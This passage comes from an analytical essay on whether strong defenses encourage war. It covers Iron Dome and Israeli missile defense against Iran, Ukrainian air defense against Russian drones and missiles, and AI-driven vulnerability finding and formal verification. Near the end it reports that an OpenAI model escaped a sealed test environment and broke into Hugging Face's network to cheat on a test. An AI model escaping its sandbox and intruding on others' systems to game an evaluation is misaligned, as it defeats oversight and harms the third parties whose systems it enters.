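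In 2014, insurance claims per rocket were 75 percent lower than in the Lebanon war and 59 percent lower than in the Gaza war of 2008–09, which suggests that Iron Dome stopped between 59 and 75 percent of the dangerous rockets. In the eight-day Gaza war of November 2012, claims per rocket were 32 percent lower than in Lebanon but 10 percent higher than in 2008–09, so Iron Dome probably stopped a third of the dangerous rockets at most. The military had said that Iron Dome intercepted 85 percent of the rockets it engaged in 2012, and reported 58 hits on urban areas. The police reported 109 hits, and the insurance claims suggest 147 to 209.

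Armstrong considers Postol's figure too low even for 2012 but finds Lloyd's plausible. His method is indirect and relies on Israeli government data. His results also support part of Postol's argument. He estimates that Israel's rocket casualties in 2014 would have been more than fifty times higher without any countermeasures, and that shelters and warnings cut them by a factor of about nine, Iron Dome by three, and the destruction of rockets on the ground by two.

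Iron Dome seems to have kept improving. In The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*, Armstrong estimated that 2.8 percent of the rockets fired in the 2021 Gaza war hit populated areas, compared with 3.6 percent in 2014, even though more of the 2021 rockets were headed for those areas. His figures imply that Iron Dome stopped about 90 percent of the threats in 2021. Israel claimed that it stopped 97 percent in later fighting with Islamic Jihad, another Gaza group.

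Iran's ballistic missiles have been harder to stop. Iran attacked Israel directly in April and October 2024, and the two countries fought for 12 days in June 2025 and for about 40 days in 2026.

| Attack | Official interception rate | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 99% of missiles and drones | 9 or 10 hits from 50 to 70 missiles that threatened Israel |
| October 2024 | None published | 9 or 10 hits from 50 to 65 missiles that threatened the Tel Aviv area |
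| June 2025 | 86% of missiles | 50 to 60 hits from 525 missiles |
| 2026 | About 92% of missiles by March 22 | 90 impacts from about 550 missiles by the war's end |

The 99 percent figure for April 2024 includes more than 200 slow drones, which aircraft from five countries shot down, and about half of the ballistic missiles, which failed on their own. Fetter and Wright counted only the ballistic missiles that threatened Israel and concluded that, in both 2024 attacks, the defenses stopped 80 to 85 percent of the ones they engaged. In October, at least 32 missiles hit Nevatim, an air base in the desert, but Israel may have saved its interceptors for more populated areas.

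The June 2025 interception rate comes from Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*, and the count of hits from Alma Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front*. For 2026, Arab News' *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted* (2026) quotes a military spokesman, and Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gives the military's totals after the ceasefire. By those totals, about one missile in six reached the ground in Israel, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's 92 percent unless performance fell sharply in the last weeks or he omitted some impacts. The interception rate has stayed at roughly 80 to 90 percent since 2024, even though Israel kept upgrading the software.

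### A costly way to stop a cheap missile

A rocket from a Gaza workshop costs far less than the interceptor that stops it. But the interceptor also saves what the rocket would have hit. Armstrong's figures put the cost of interceptors in 2014 at between $0.4 million and $1.2 million for each casualty they prevented. The air and ground campaign in Gaza cost about $19 million for each rocket casualty it prevented, and more Israeli soldiers were casualties than the civilians it spared from rockets. (The campaign had other aims too, such as destroying tunnels.)

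The exchange with Iran is less favorable. Fetter and Wright think Iran can probably build a medium-range missile for less than $1 million. Two Arrows cost $4 million to $8 million, and two of the U.S. Navy's SM-3 interceptors cost $20 million to $25 million. They estimate that in October 2024 the Arrows and the property damage together cost one to three times as much as the damage would have cost without interceptors. That comparison doesn't include the lives saved, which are the main reason for missile defense.

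### When leaders held back

In 2012 Israel massed troops near Gaza but did not invade. In *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, missile defense scholar Azriel Bermant (2026) attributes this to Iron Dome, whose success he says removed the need for a costly ground offensive. Similarly, in an early model by Armstrong, described by INFORMS, a society of operations researchers, invading Gaza became six to eight times less valuable to Israel if Iron Dome worked as the military claimed.

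Iron Dome probably did not work as well as claimed in 2012. Armstrong later wrote in *Iron Dome* that its value that year may have been largely symbolic. But the belief that it worked calmed the public and gave the government time, which may have been enough. In 2014 Iron Dome worked much better, yet Israel still sent in ground troops after ten days of air strikes, so a good shield did not reliably prevent a ground war. Goldman (2014) argued in *More than a Missile* that Iron Dome at least let Israel keep its military aims narrow.

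Iran's attack in April 2024 is better evidence of restraint. After the defenses stopped nearly everything, President Biden reportedly advised Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win", and Israel's response was small. Netanyahu would have found that advice much harder to follow if dozens of missiles had hit Tel Aviv. But Iran had aimed at military sites away from crowded areas, perhaps to avoid a wider war, so the defenses were not the only reason Israel could show restraint.

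### When the shield made attacking easier

Israel can hold back ground troops and still bomb from the air. The Israeli political scientist Yagil Levy argues that Iron Dome relieved Israel of concern about its own casualties and so gave it freedom of action against Hamas. An opinion article in Countercurrents (2021) applies his argument to that year's air strikes on Gaza. Israel had also bombed Gaza heavily in 2008–09, before it had Iron Dome, so such strikes did not depend on the system, but it probably made them easier to sustain.

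The case is stronger for June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Its leaders knew that Iran would fire back, and Bermant thinks the shield made them more confident that casualties would be manageable. At least 33 Israelis died. Israel also had other reasons to attack. It feared an Iranian bomb, and it had already destroyed Iran's Russian-supplied air defenses, which made the attack less dangerous for its pilots.

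Israeli officials sometimes link air defense to the freedom to act. During the 2026 war, Defense Minister Israel Katz said that building more Arrow interceptors would ensure "continued freedom of action", according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD to Accelerate Arrow Interceptor Production* (2026).

That war began on February 28, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. It looked a little like the scenario in which Country A strikes first and its shield then deals with a ragged retaliation. Israel believed Iran had planned several barrages a day, each of dozens of missiles, but after the first few days Iran managed only about ten missiles a day. American intelligence thought Iran still had about 70 percent of its missiles, so the strikes seem to have disrupted its ability to launch them more than they reduced its stock. Iran may also have been saving missiles for later.

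A limited supply of interceptors can be a reason to strike early, because each launcher destroyed on the ground leaves fewer missiles to intercept. In theory, good air defense frees an air force from hunting missile launchers, a task that took up to a third of the missions planned for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. But the day before the 2026 war began, The Algemeiner's *Israel Shores Up Air Defenses, Expected to Hit Iran Launchers Early* (2026) reported that Israel was expected to attack Iran's launchers at the start to ease the strain on its interceptors.

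### Running out of interceptors

Defending Israel strained the American supply of THAAD interceptors. The United States fired about 150 of them for Israel in June 2025, according to an estimate in Fortune (2026). Arms Control Wonk, a website on nuclear and missile issues, could confirm only 39, but noted that the United States produced 12 that fiscal year.

Israel relied largely on American interceptors to defend itself against Iran in 2026. The United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors, about half its stock, and more than 100 ship-launched interceptors. Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 David's Sling interceptors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026) attributes these figures to American officials. The resulting shortage of American interceptors worried Japan and South Korea, which depend on them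 too.

In March, American officials said that Israel had told them it was critically low on ballistic missile interceptors, Ynetnews reported. Israel denied a shortage, but it was saving its Arrow interceptors. According to The Jerusalem Post, it used improved versions of David's Sling and even Iron Dome against threats they were not designed for. That month, missiles got through to the towns of Dimona and Arad. Defense officials quoted in Ynetnews' *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* cited pressure on interceptor stocks and the limits of intercepting at lower altitudes.

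The shortage also provides unusual evidence about how air defense affects the freedom to attack. In July 2026, after nearly two weeks of renewed exchanges with Iran, President Trump set aside plans for a major escalation, reportedly in part because Iran's response might use up the interceptors protecting American forces in the Middle East. If a shortage of interceptors can hold a leader back, an ample supply presumably made it easier for him to attack. But *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) quotes Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, who cautions that nobody can know whether the shortage was decisive. Israel had also gone to war in February with limited supplies, so a shortage does not always prevent an attack.

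Late that July, the Israeli military was still warning that depleted stockpiles were undermining its readiness for another war with Iran (Azulay, 2026). By November it had extended the range of David's Sling, whose interceptors cost about a third as much as an Arrow-3. An Israeli air defense officer said the country could now withstand weeks of attacks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ukrainian by Sizov (2026). The newspaper Maariv's military commentator made a bolder claim, relayed by NEWSru.co.il (2026), that Israel's interceptors now exceed its opponents' offensive capacity for the first time. Outsiders can't check this because both numbers are secret and Iran is rebuilding its arsenal.

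### How opponents adapted

The simplest way to counter missile defense is to fire more rockets at once. By 2018 Hamas had more than 10,000 rockets and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had about 120,000. Attackers can also aim better. About 24 percent of the rockets that reached Israel from Gaza in 2014 threatened populated areas, compared with 36 percent in 2021 and 40 percent in the later round of fighting with Islamic Jihad. But Hamas and Hezbollah were already building up their rockets before Iron Dome was deployed in 2011, so it is at most part of the reason for these changes.

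Iran's changes are easier to connect with Israel's air defense. About half of the ballistic missiles Iran tried to fire in April 2024 failed. In October it used more of its newer models, and only about 10 percent seem to have failed at launch. In 2026 it put cluster warheads on many missiles. These release dozens of small bombs, far too many for the defender to stop unless it hits the missile first. Cluster missiles caused 64 of the 2026 war's 90 impacts. They did limited harm to people in shelters, and the Israeli military said they killed nobody inside one.

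Hamas's most damaging attack was a ground assault that did not depend on getting rockets past Iron Dome. On October 7, 2023, its fighters broke through the border fence under cover of a large rocket barrage and killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians. Hamas had also raided Israel through a tunnel in 2006, before Iron Dome was in service, so the 2023 assault is weak evidence that the shield pushed Hamas toward attacking on the ground.

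A related claim is that Iron Dome made the conflict tolerable enough for Israeli leaders to put off settling it. Levy suggested something like this before 2023. In a blog post written after the attack, Hilkowitz argued that the system enabled a culture of avoidance but did not create it. The claim is plausible, because voters can more easily live with rockets that rarely kill anyone, but it is nearly impossible to test. Peace talks had broken down in 2010, before the first battery arrived, and both sides had many other reasons not to compromise. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Effective Population Defense Against Ballistic Missiles* argues nearly the opposite, that the system reversed a war of attrition and left the attackers seeking a ceasefire.

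### Both restraint and freedom

The shield made restraint easier after an enemy's attack had failed, because the public had less to avenge. It also made attacking easier when Israeli leaders already wanted to strike and the main objection was the risk of retaliation. The first effect supports the view that shields are peaceful. The second is close to what Powell's model predicts, since a state that expects to lose less from retaliation will accept more risk.

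But none of these opponents had nuclear weapons. An Iranian warhead can wreck a reinforced concrete building only within 10 or 20 meters, so Israel could tolerate a defense that let through 15 percent of incoming warheads. Fetter and Wright estimate that a single Hiroshima-sized bomb above Tel Aviv would kill 100,000 people. Israel's willingness to attack Iran while protected by such a defense is weak evidence of whether it would attack a country that could strike it with nuclear weapons.

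Israel's wars also can't test the other half of the treaty's reasoning, that a rival may fire early because it fears losing its weapons. However much Iran feared an attack, it would have gained little by firing first, because its missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Israel's forces on the ground and Israel has nuclear weapons.

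## What did effective air defense change for Ukraine?

Israel's opponents had no nuclear weapons, but Ukraine is fighting Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Since Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine has shot down tens of thousands of Russian drones and missiles. The war is therefore the best available case for studying how a nuclear power reacts when another country learns to stop most of what it fires.

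### Microphones, machine guns and Patriots

Russia's most common long-range weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. The standard model has a propeller, flies at about 180 kilometers per hour and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Ukraine detects these drones with radar and with thousands of microphones on poles, which pick up engine noise and cost a few hundred dollars each. Gun crews follow the radar picture on tablets. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes a commander near Kyiv whose screen shows a circle around the airspace his team protects with heavy machine guns.

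Ukraine's other cheap weapon is the interceptor drone, a small, fast drone that rams an incoming drone or explodes beside it. Each interceptor costs a few thousand dollars, so even three or four of them cost less than the Shahed they are used against. This is a rare case in which the cost-exchange ratio favors the defender.

Ukraine needs much more expensive weapons to stop missiles. It uses fighter jets and ground-based missiles against cruise missiles. Against ballistic missiles it relies mainly on Patriot, an American system whose interceptors cost about $4 million each. Russia has exploited that price with the Banderol, a small jet-powered missile that carries twice the explosive of an ordinary long-range drone. Welsch (2026) estimates in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that a Banderol costs a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor, or roughly $400,000.

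AI has a limited role in Ukraine's air defense. According to ABC News, Ukraine uses AI and electronic jamming to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors where interceptors are waiting, and manufacturers are training AI to guide interceptors as they pursue drones. Some interceptors can already home in on a target by themselves. The American-made Merops, which costs about $15,000, can steer itself when jamming cuts its radio link. But people still fly most interceptors, and training the pilots is one reason a new model can take six months to reach the front in large numbers. Russia also automates the final stage of flight. Its newer Geran-4 drone has wide-angle cameras and can keep following a target after losing contact with its operator.

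### How much gets through

Ukraine's air force publishes daily counts of what it has shot down, and most outside estimates start from them. The figures below come from the July issue of a newsletter by Marcus Welsch, a data analyst who keeps a database of the air war, and from the previous issue, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (2026).

| 2026 | Drones launched | Drones stopped | Cruise missiles stopped | Ballistic missiles launched | Ballistic missiles stopped |
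|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | about 7,500 | 91.5% | 78% | 92 | 26% |
| June | 5,744 | 90.1% | 79% | 94 | 41% |
| July | 4,861 | 86.8% | 68% | 123 | 28% |

Ukraine's high interception rate against drones makes its defense look better than it is. In July about 640 drones and about 170 missiles got through, but the missiles carried nearly three-quarters of the explosive that Ukraine failed to stop.

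Many of the drones Russia launches are decoys. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which only 3,065 were strike drones. Shooting down a decoy raises the interception rate without protecting anything, but crews that can't tell decoys from strike drones have to shoot at both.

Ukrainian officials don't always agree on the share of drones Ukraine stops. In December 2026 the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. A week earlier, the General Staff's figure for drones without jet engines was 91 percent (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

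### Russia makes the drones faster

In early 2026 Ukraine was winning the contest against Russian drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones flew nearly 55 percent more missions in March than in February, and that by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. The number of drones getting past the defenses had been falling since the previous autumn.

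Russia responded by putting jet engines on its drones. It launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. They are roughly three times as fast as the propeller model and can fly much higher, beyond the reach of machine guns. A jet drone detected 50 kilometers from a city arrives in less than six minutes, compared with about 17 minutes for a propeller drone.

Speed also changes the geometry of the chase. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 kilometers per hour. At 350, an interceptor can catch a propeller drone from behind, but it can't catch a jet drone flying at 540. It can hit one only by starting out in front, within an angle of the drone's path given by

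sin(angle) = interceptor speed ÷ drone speed.

In this case the angle is about 40 degrees on either side. It shrinks to 26 degrees against a drone flying at 800 kilometers per hour. *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that such drones are on the way. Better guidance software can help an interceptor use the available angle but can't widen it. Steering drones into corridors helps more because it brings them toward interceptors already in position.

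In September Ukraine stopped only 55 percent of the jet drones. It has improved quickly since then.

| 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | President Zelensky |
| October | about 4,000 | 66% | General Staff |
| November (night attacks only) | 2,809 | 73% | Air force data |
| Early December | not given | at least 80% | Drapatyi |

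The September and December figures come from Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). The October rate is from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The number of launches follows from that rate and the 2,688 jet drones reported shot down in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Owl Insight compiled the November data in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

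Fighter planes made much of the difference. Drapatyi said F-16s bring down 40 percent of the jet drones. New interceptor drones are arriving more slowly. A German-Ukrainian model shot down its first jet drone in November, according to Euronews' *Deutsch-ukrainische Abfangdrohne schießt russische Jet-Drohne ab* (2026).

But F-16s are an expensive substitute for interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. An air-to-air missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars or more, and Drapatyi said Ukraine has trouble getting enough of them. In October many of the planes were out of service awaiting repairs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, observed in September that the jet drones threaten the cheap layer that keeps the whole defense affordable, though they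 do not defeat Ukraine's missile defenses. Ukraine has recovered most of its old interception rate, but at a higher cost, at least until the new interceptors arrive in large numbers.

Russia has paid for the change as well. It can't make enough jet engines, so it has to import costly ones from China.

### Empty launchers

Ukraine has done much worse against ballistic missiles. Russia modified the flight paths of its Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles, making it harder for Patriot to correct its aim. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. Ukrainian crews partly recovered and learned to throw the Kinzhal off course by jamming it. Russia then made the missiles dive more steeply at the end of their flight.

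The bigger problem in 2026 was a lack of interceptors. In three large attacks, mostly on Kyiv, Ukraine stopped 44 percent of the ballistic missiles on June 15, 17 percent on July 2 and none on July 6, but at least 95 percent of the cruise missiles each time. Welsch's explanation is that Ukraine was running out of Patriot interceptors. This is probably right, because if Ukraine's radars or crews had been failing, the cruise missiles should have gotten through too.

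By autumn Ukraine had almost no interceptors to fire. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September through most of November. The air force didn't publish the number launched, so the 8 percent depends on an outside group's estimate. Russia was firing about 120 missiles a month. At two interceptors per missile, Ukraine would have needed 240 a month, and Zelensky said it was getting 12. The Pentagon was delaying about 60 more, some of which European countries had already paid for.

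Better software would have done little about this. It might have let Ukraine fire one interceptor at a missile instead of two, or save interceptors for missiles headed toward the most important targets. Even if every interceptor had hit, 12 a month would have stopped only a tenth of the missiles.

### Kept in the war, but not safe

Air defense mattered most at the start. In 2022 Ukraine moved many of its Soviet-built missile launchers before Russia could bomb them, and enough survived that Russian pilots could never fly freely over the country. If Ukraine had lost control of its airspace in the first weeks, it might not have been fighting four years later. Russian pilots still mostly stay out of range and release glide bombs, which have wings and can travel 100 kilometers or more. Ukraine has no direct defense against these bombs, and Welsch cites estimates that Russia will drop over 75,000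 of them in 2026, up from about 60,000 in 2025.

The defense has not made Ukrainians safe. Fenbert reports that 2026 has been the deadliest year for civilians since 2022. Ukraine can generate about 12 gigawatts of electricity, down from 54.5 before 2014. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026) interprets the bombing as coercion meant to wear down Ukraine's ability to fight, govern and negotiate. Each drone Ukraine stops weakens that pressure, which gives Russia plenty of reason to want the defenses gone even if they don't affect its nuclear deterrent.

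### Did Russia fear for its deterrent?

Russia has shown no public sign of treating Ukraine's air defense as a threat to its ability to retaliate. When the United States promised Patriots in December 2022, Putin called the system old, said that Russia would find an antidote, and complained that sending it would only prolong the war. In 2018, he had been far more alarmed about American interceptors.

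Russia's choice of weapons fits this. Jet drones, decoys and the Banderol let Russia hit Ukrainian power stations and ports at a tolerable price, but they would add almost nothing to a nuclear strike on the United States. Russian officials may still have worried in private.

Russia did have one reason to worry, because each time a Patriot hits an Iskander-M or Kinzhal, the United States may learn something about how to stop the nuclear version. Both missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and Putin had presented the Kinzhal in 2018 as a weapon that no defense could stop. But these are regional weapons. The missiles that deter the United States fly much farther and faster, and Patriot is not built to stop them.

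Between nuclear rivals, a shield is dangerous because it could stop the few warheads that survive a first strike. Ukraine could not use a better shield this way, because it has no means of destroying Russia's nuclear forces first. If Russia had 1,500 warheads ready to launch and Ukraine could stop 95 percent of them, as it does with propeller drones on a good night, 75 would still land. A rival with the same shield that could also destroy 95 percent of the warheads before launch would face about four. Even a perfect shield over Ukraine would not protect the United States, the only country that could plausibly try to disarm Russia, so Russia could still retaliate against it.

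Who owns a defense system matters more than where it is. Romania and Poland can't disarm Russia any more than Ukraine can, but Russia has complained for years about the interceptor bases in both countries. Those bases belong to the United States, which also has the missiles and submarines for a first strike. If Ukraine's radars and interceptors became part of an American network, Russia might see them the same way it sees those bases.

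Ukraine came closest to threatening Russia's nuclear forces with an attack rather than with its air defenses. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, its security service launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia. By Ukraine's count, they hit about 40 strategic bombers at four airfields. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia replied with conventional strikes, and it still had its nuclear missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines. If a nuclear-armed country with a good missile shield had carried out the same raid, Moscow would have had to consider whether it was the start of a disarming strike.

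Air defense doesn't seem to have made Ukraine bolder, the way it sometimes made Israel bolder. Ukraine launched as many air strikes on Crimea and Russian territory in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, and kept up the campaign that summer while its defense against ballistic missiles was collapsing. The strikes increased mainly because Ukraine had longer-range drones and earlier attacks had opened gaps in Russia's air defenses. Russia was also bombing Ukraine whatever Ukraine did, so Ukraine had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace.

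This suggests that the AI in Ukraine's interceptors is among the least dangerous kinds of defensive AI. It helps a small drone hit a Shahed, but that drone can't reach a warhead in space, and the software wouldn't help Ukraine find a Russian submarine. A nuclear rival would have more reason to worry about AI that identifies mobile air-defense launchers deep inside Russia, because a similar system might be trained to recognize the trucks that carry ICBMs.

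## What if one country's networks could not be hacked?

Interceptors cannot stop an attacker who hacks the computers that run a country's power stations, water systems or military communications. If a country could keep out every such attacker, its rivals might fear that defense for much the same reasons they might fear a missile shield. No country is close to this, but AI brought it nearer in 2026.

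### What Mythos could do

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. It also found a mistake in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, adds that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to look for ways to take over computers remotely and had working attacks by morning.

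Anthropic concluded in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at this work, which is slightly short of superhuman on the scale described earlier. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and a few other partners, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. This was meant to let them fix their flaws before attackers had similar models. All the partners it named were American. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for several levels of access.

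### Found faster than fixed

Finding a flaw is only the first step in removing it. Somebody has to confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write a repair (a patch), check that it breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. Anthropic reported in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that these later steps now limited how fast flaws could be fixed. The company and its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

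Outsiders can follow this process only for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, because companies mostly patch their own products in private. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives Anthropic's open-source totals as of November 2.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside experts checked | 6,376 (94% were valid) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
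| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Garrity noted in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen explains that the higher figure of 629 includes patches that maintainers published without answering Anthropic's report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a reason to prefer its own count. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched about one in eight reported flaws.

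Some of the reports were also of little use. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, found that 19 of the first 34 Anthropic reports he assessed did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

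The open-source figures probably make the overall pace of repair look slower than it is, because volunteers maintain much of that software. Companies fix their own code faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). By October, Glasswing participants had together verified at least 129,000 flaws (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)), but outsiders can't tell how many of those have been fixed.

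A network's defenses, like a missile shield, have to be nearly perfect to keep attackers out. Suppose a network has 200 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to get in. If the defender fixes 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has a 64 percent chance. If the defender fixes 99 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But better AI could raise the attacker's chance of finding each of the two remaining flaws to 50 percent, which would bring the chance of getting in back up to 75 percent.

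That last step is too pessimistic if both sides use similar AI, because the defender will already have found the flaws that such a model finds easily. There is some evidence that separate searches find the same flaws. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of its findings as duplicates, and Garrity thinks that flaws left unreported for months are increasingly likely to be found by someone else. This overlap helps a defender who patches promptly, but it also means that an attacker may already know about many of the flaws still waiting for a patch.

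### Proving that a program cannot crash

A programmer can prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of hunting for them one at a time. This is called formal verification, and it used to be very slow. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

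In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work. Google already had "fuzz tests" for these libraries, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for a crash. No fuzz test can try every input, because the number of possible files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

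The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without crashing or misusing its memory. Claude had to prove the statement from the program's machine instructions. When the statement was false, the attempt to prove it exposed the bug. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs this way and prepared fixes for them. The finished proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

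No person could read that much, so a small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses for language models, because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

One earlier test suggested that the method could stop real attackers. As Edward Geist described in *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age* (2015), the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used such methods to build a small drone, then gave a team of hackers its complete source code and six weeks to break in. They found no way in. Geist thought that building software like this more widely would mean training large numbers of programmers to think in a radically different way. If AI writes the proofs, much of that training becomes unnecessary.

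### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property stated in the theorem. A program that sent every visitor the administrator's password would satisfy the theorem about the 123 libraries, as long as it didn't crash. Somebody has to write down what "secure" means for each program, and a mistake in that definition can leave a hole that no proof checker will detect.

The proofs also depend on a model of the machine. They apply to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries on a simulated RISC-V computer running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most servers use other processors. A real chip may have a design fault, or a rival may have tampered with it before delivery.

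People are even harder to verify. In 2021 criminals shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, after getting a password that had leaked in an unrelated breach. They would have gotten in just as easily if all the company's software had been provably correct. An employee who takes a bribe, or a technician who leaves a database open to the internet, could do similar harm.

There is also a great deal of old code to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a program of under 200,000 lines as a small target, and says that verifying even that is resource-intensive. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. Within some years, a country could plausibly have proofs for its most important systems, such as the software that controls access to a power grid or relays military orders. Making the whole country impossible to hack would take much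 longer and may never happen.

### Attackers now, defenders later?

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects AI to favor defenders in the long run. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI is good at spotting unusual patterns quickly, which is mostly what defense requires, but bad at the creativity and deception needed for a serious attack on a network. Large organizations, which have the most to lose, also benefit most because they have the most data to train their defenses on.

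His main example is an accident in 2026. An OpenAI model escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, trying one thing after another. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost at once with its own AI agents.

The episode offers only limited support for Maschmeyer's argument. The model got in before anyone detected it. It was also trying to cheat on a test, so its clumsiness is weak evidence about an AI that an intelligence agency has trained to avoid detection. Safeguards against hacking also hindered the defense. They blocked Hugging Face from analyzing the intrusion with Anthropic's models, so it had to use Chinese models instead.

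Naveen Krishnan, an intelligence officer in the U.S. Navy Reserve, thinks defenders can't keep up because they have to find and patch every flaw in every system, while an attacker needs only one. AI can write a patch in minutes, but a hospital or water company may need months to approve and install it, and nobody can halt a nuclear reactor for every software update. Krishnan expected others to have models like Mythos within 6 to 18 months, too soon for these institutions to change.

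Krishnan wrote that fewer than one percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos found had been patched. That figure was bound to be low only nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, but the slow repair of open-source software since then mostly supports his point.

Krishnan and Maschmeyer disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maschmeyer also expects a dangerous period in which attackers exploit slow defenders, and he thinks small and medium-sized organizations are the most likely victims. Krishnan is writing about water companies over the next year or two, while Maschmeyer's long-run optimism is mainly about large, capable organizations. They still disagree about whether the slower organizations will ever catch up. A whole country is safe only if they do, because attackers could still cut off a city's water even if its banks were secure.

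Defenders can also mislead intruders to make up for flaws they haven't fixed. In 2015 Geist proposed surrounding power grids and military command systems with many fake ones. Maschmeyer wants to trap AI intruders in particular, for example with pointless tasks that waste their computing budget. Like decoy missile trucks, these tricks make an attacker unsure what it has found.

### Hiding in each other's networks

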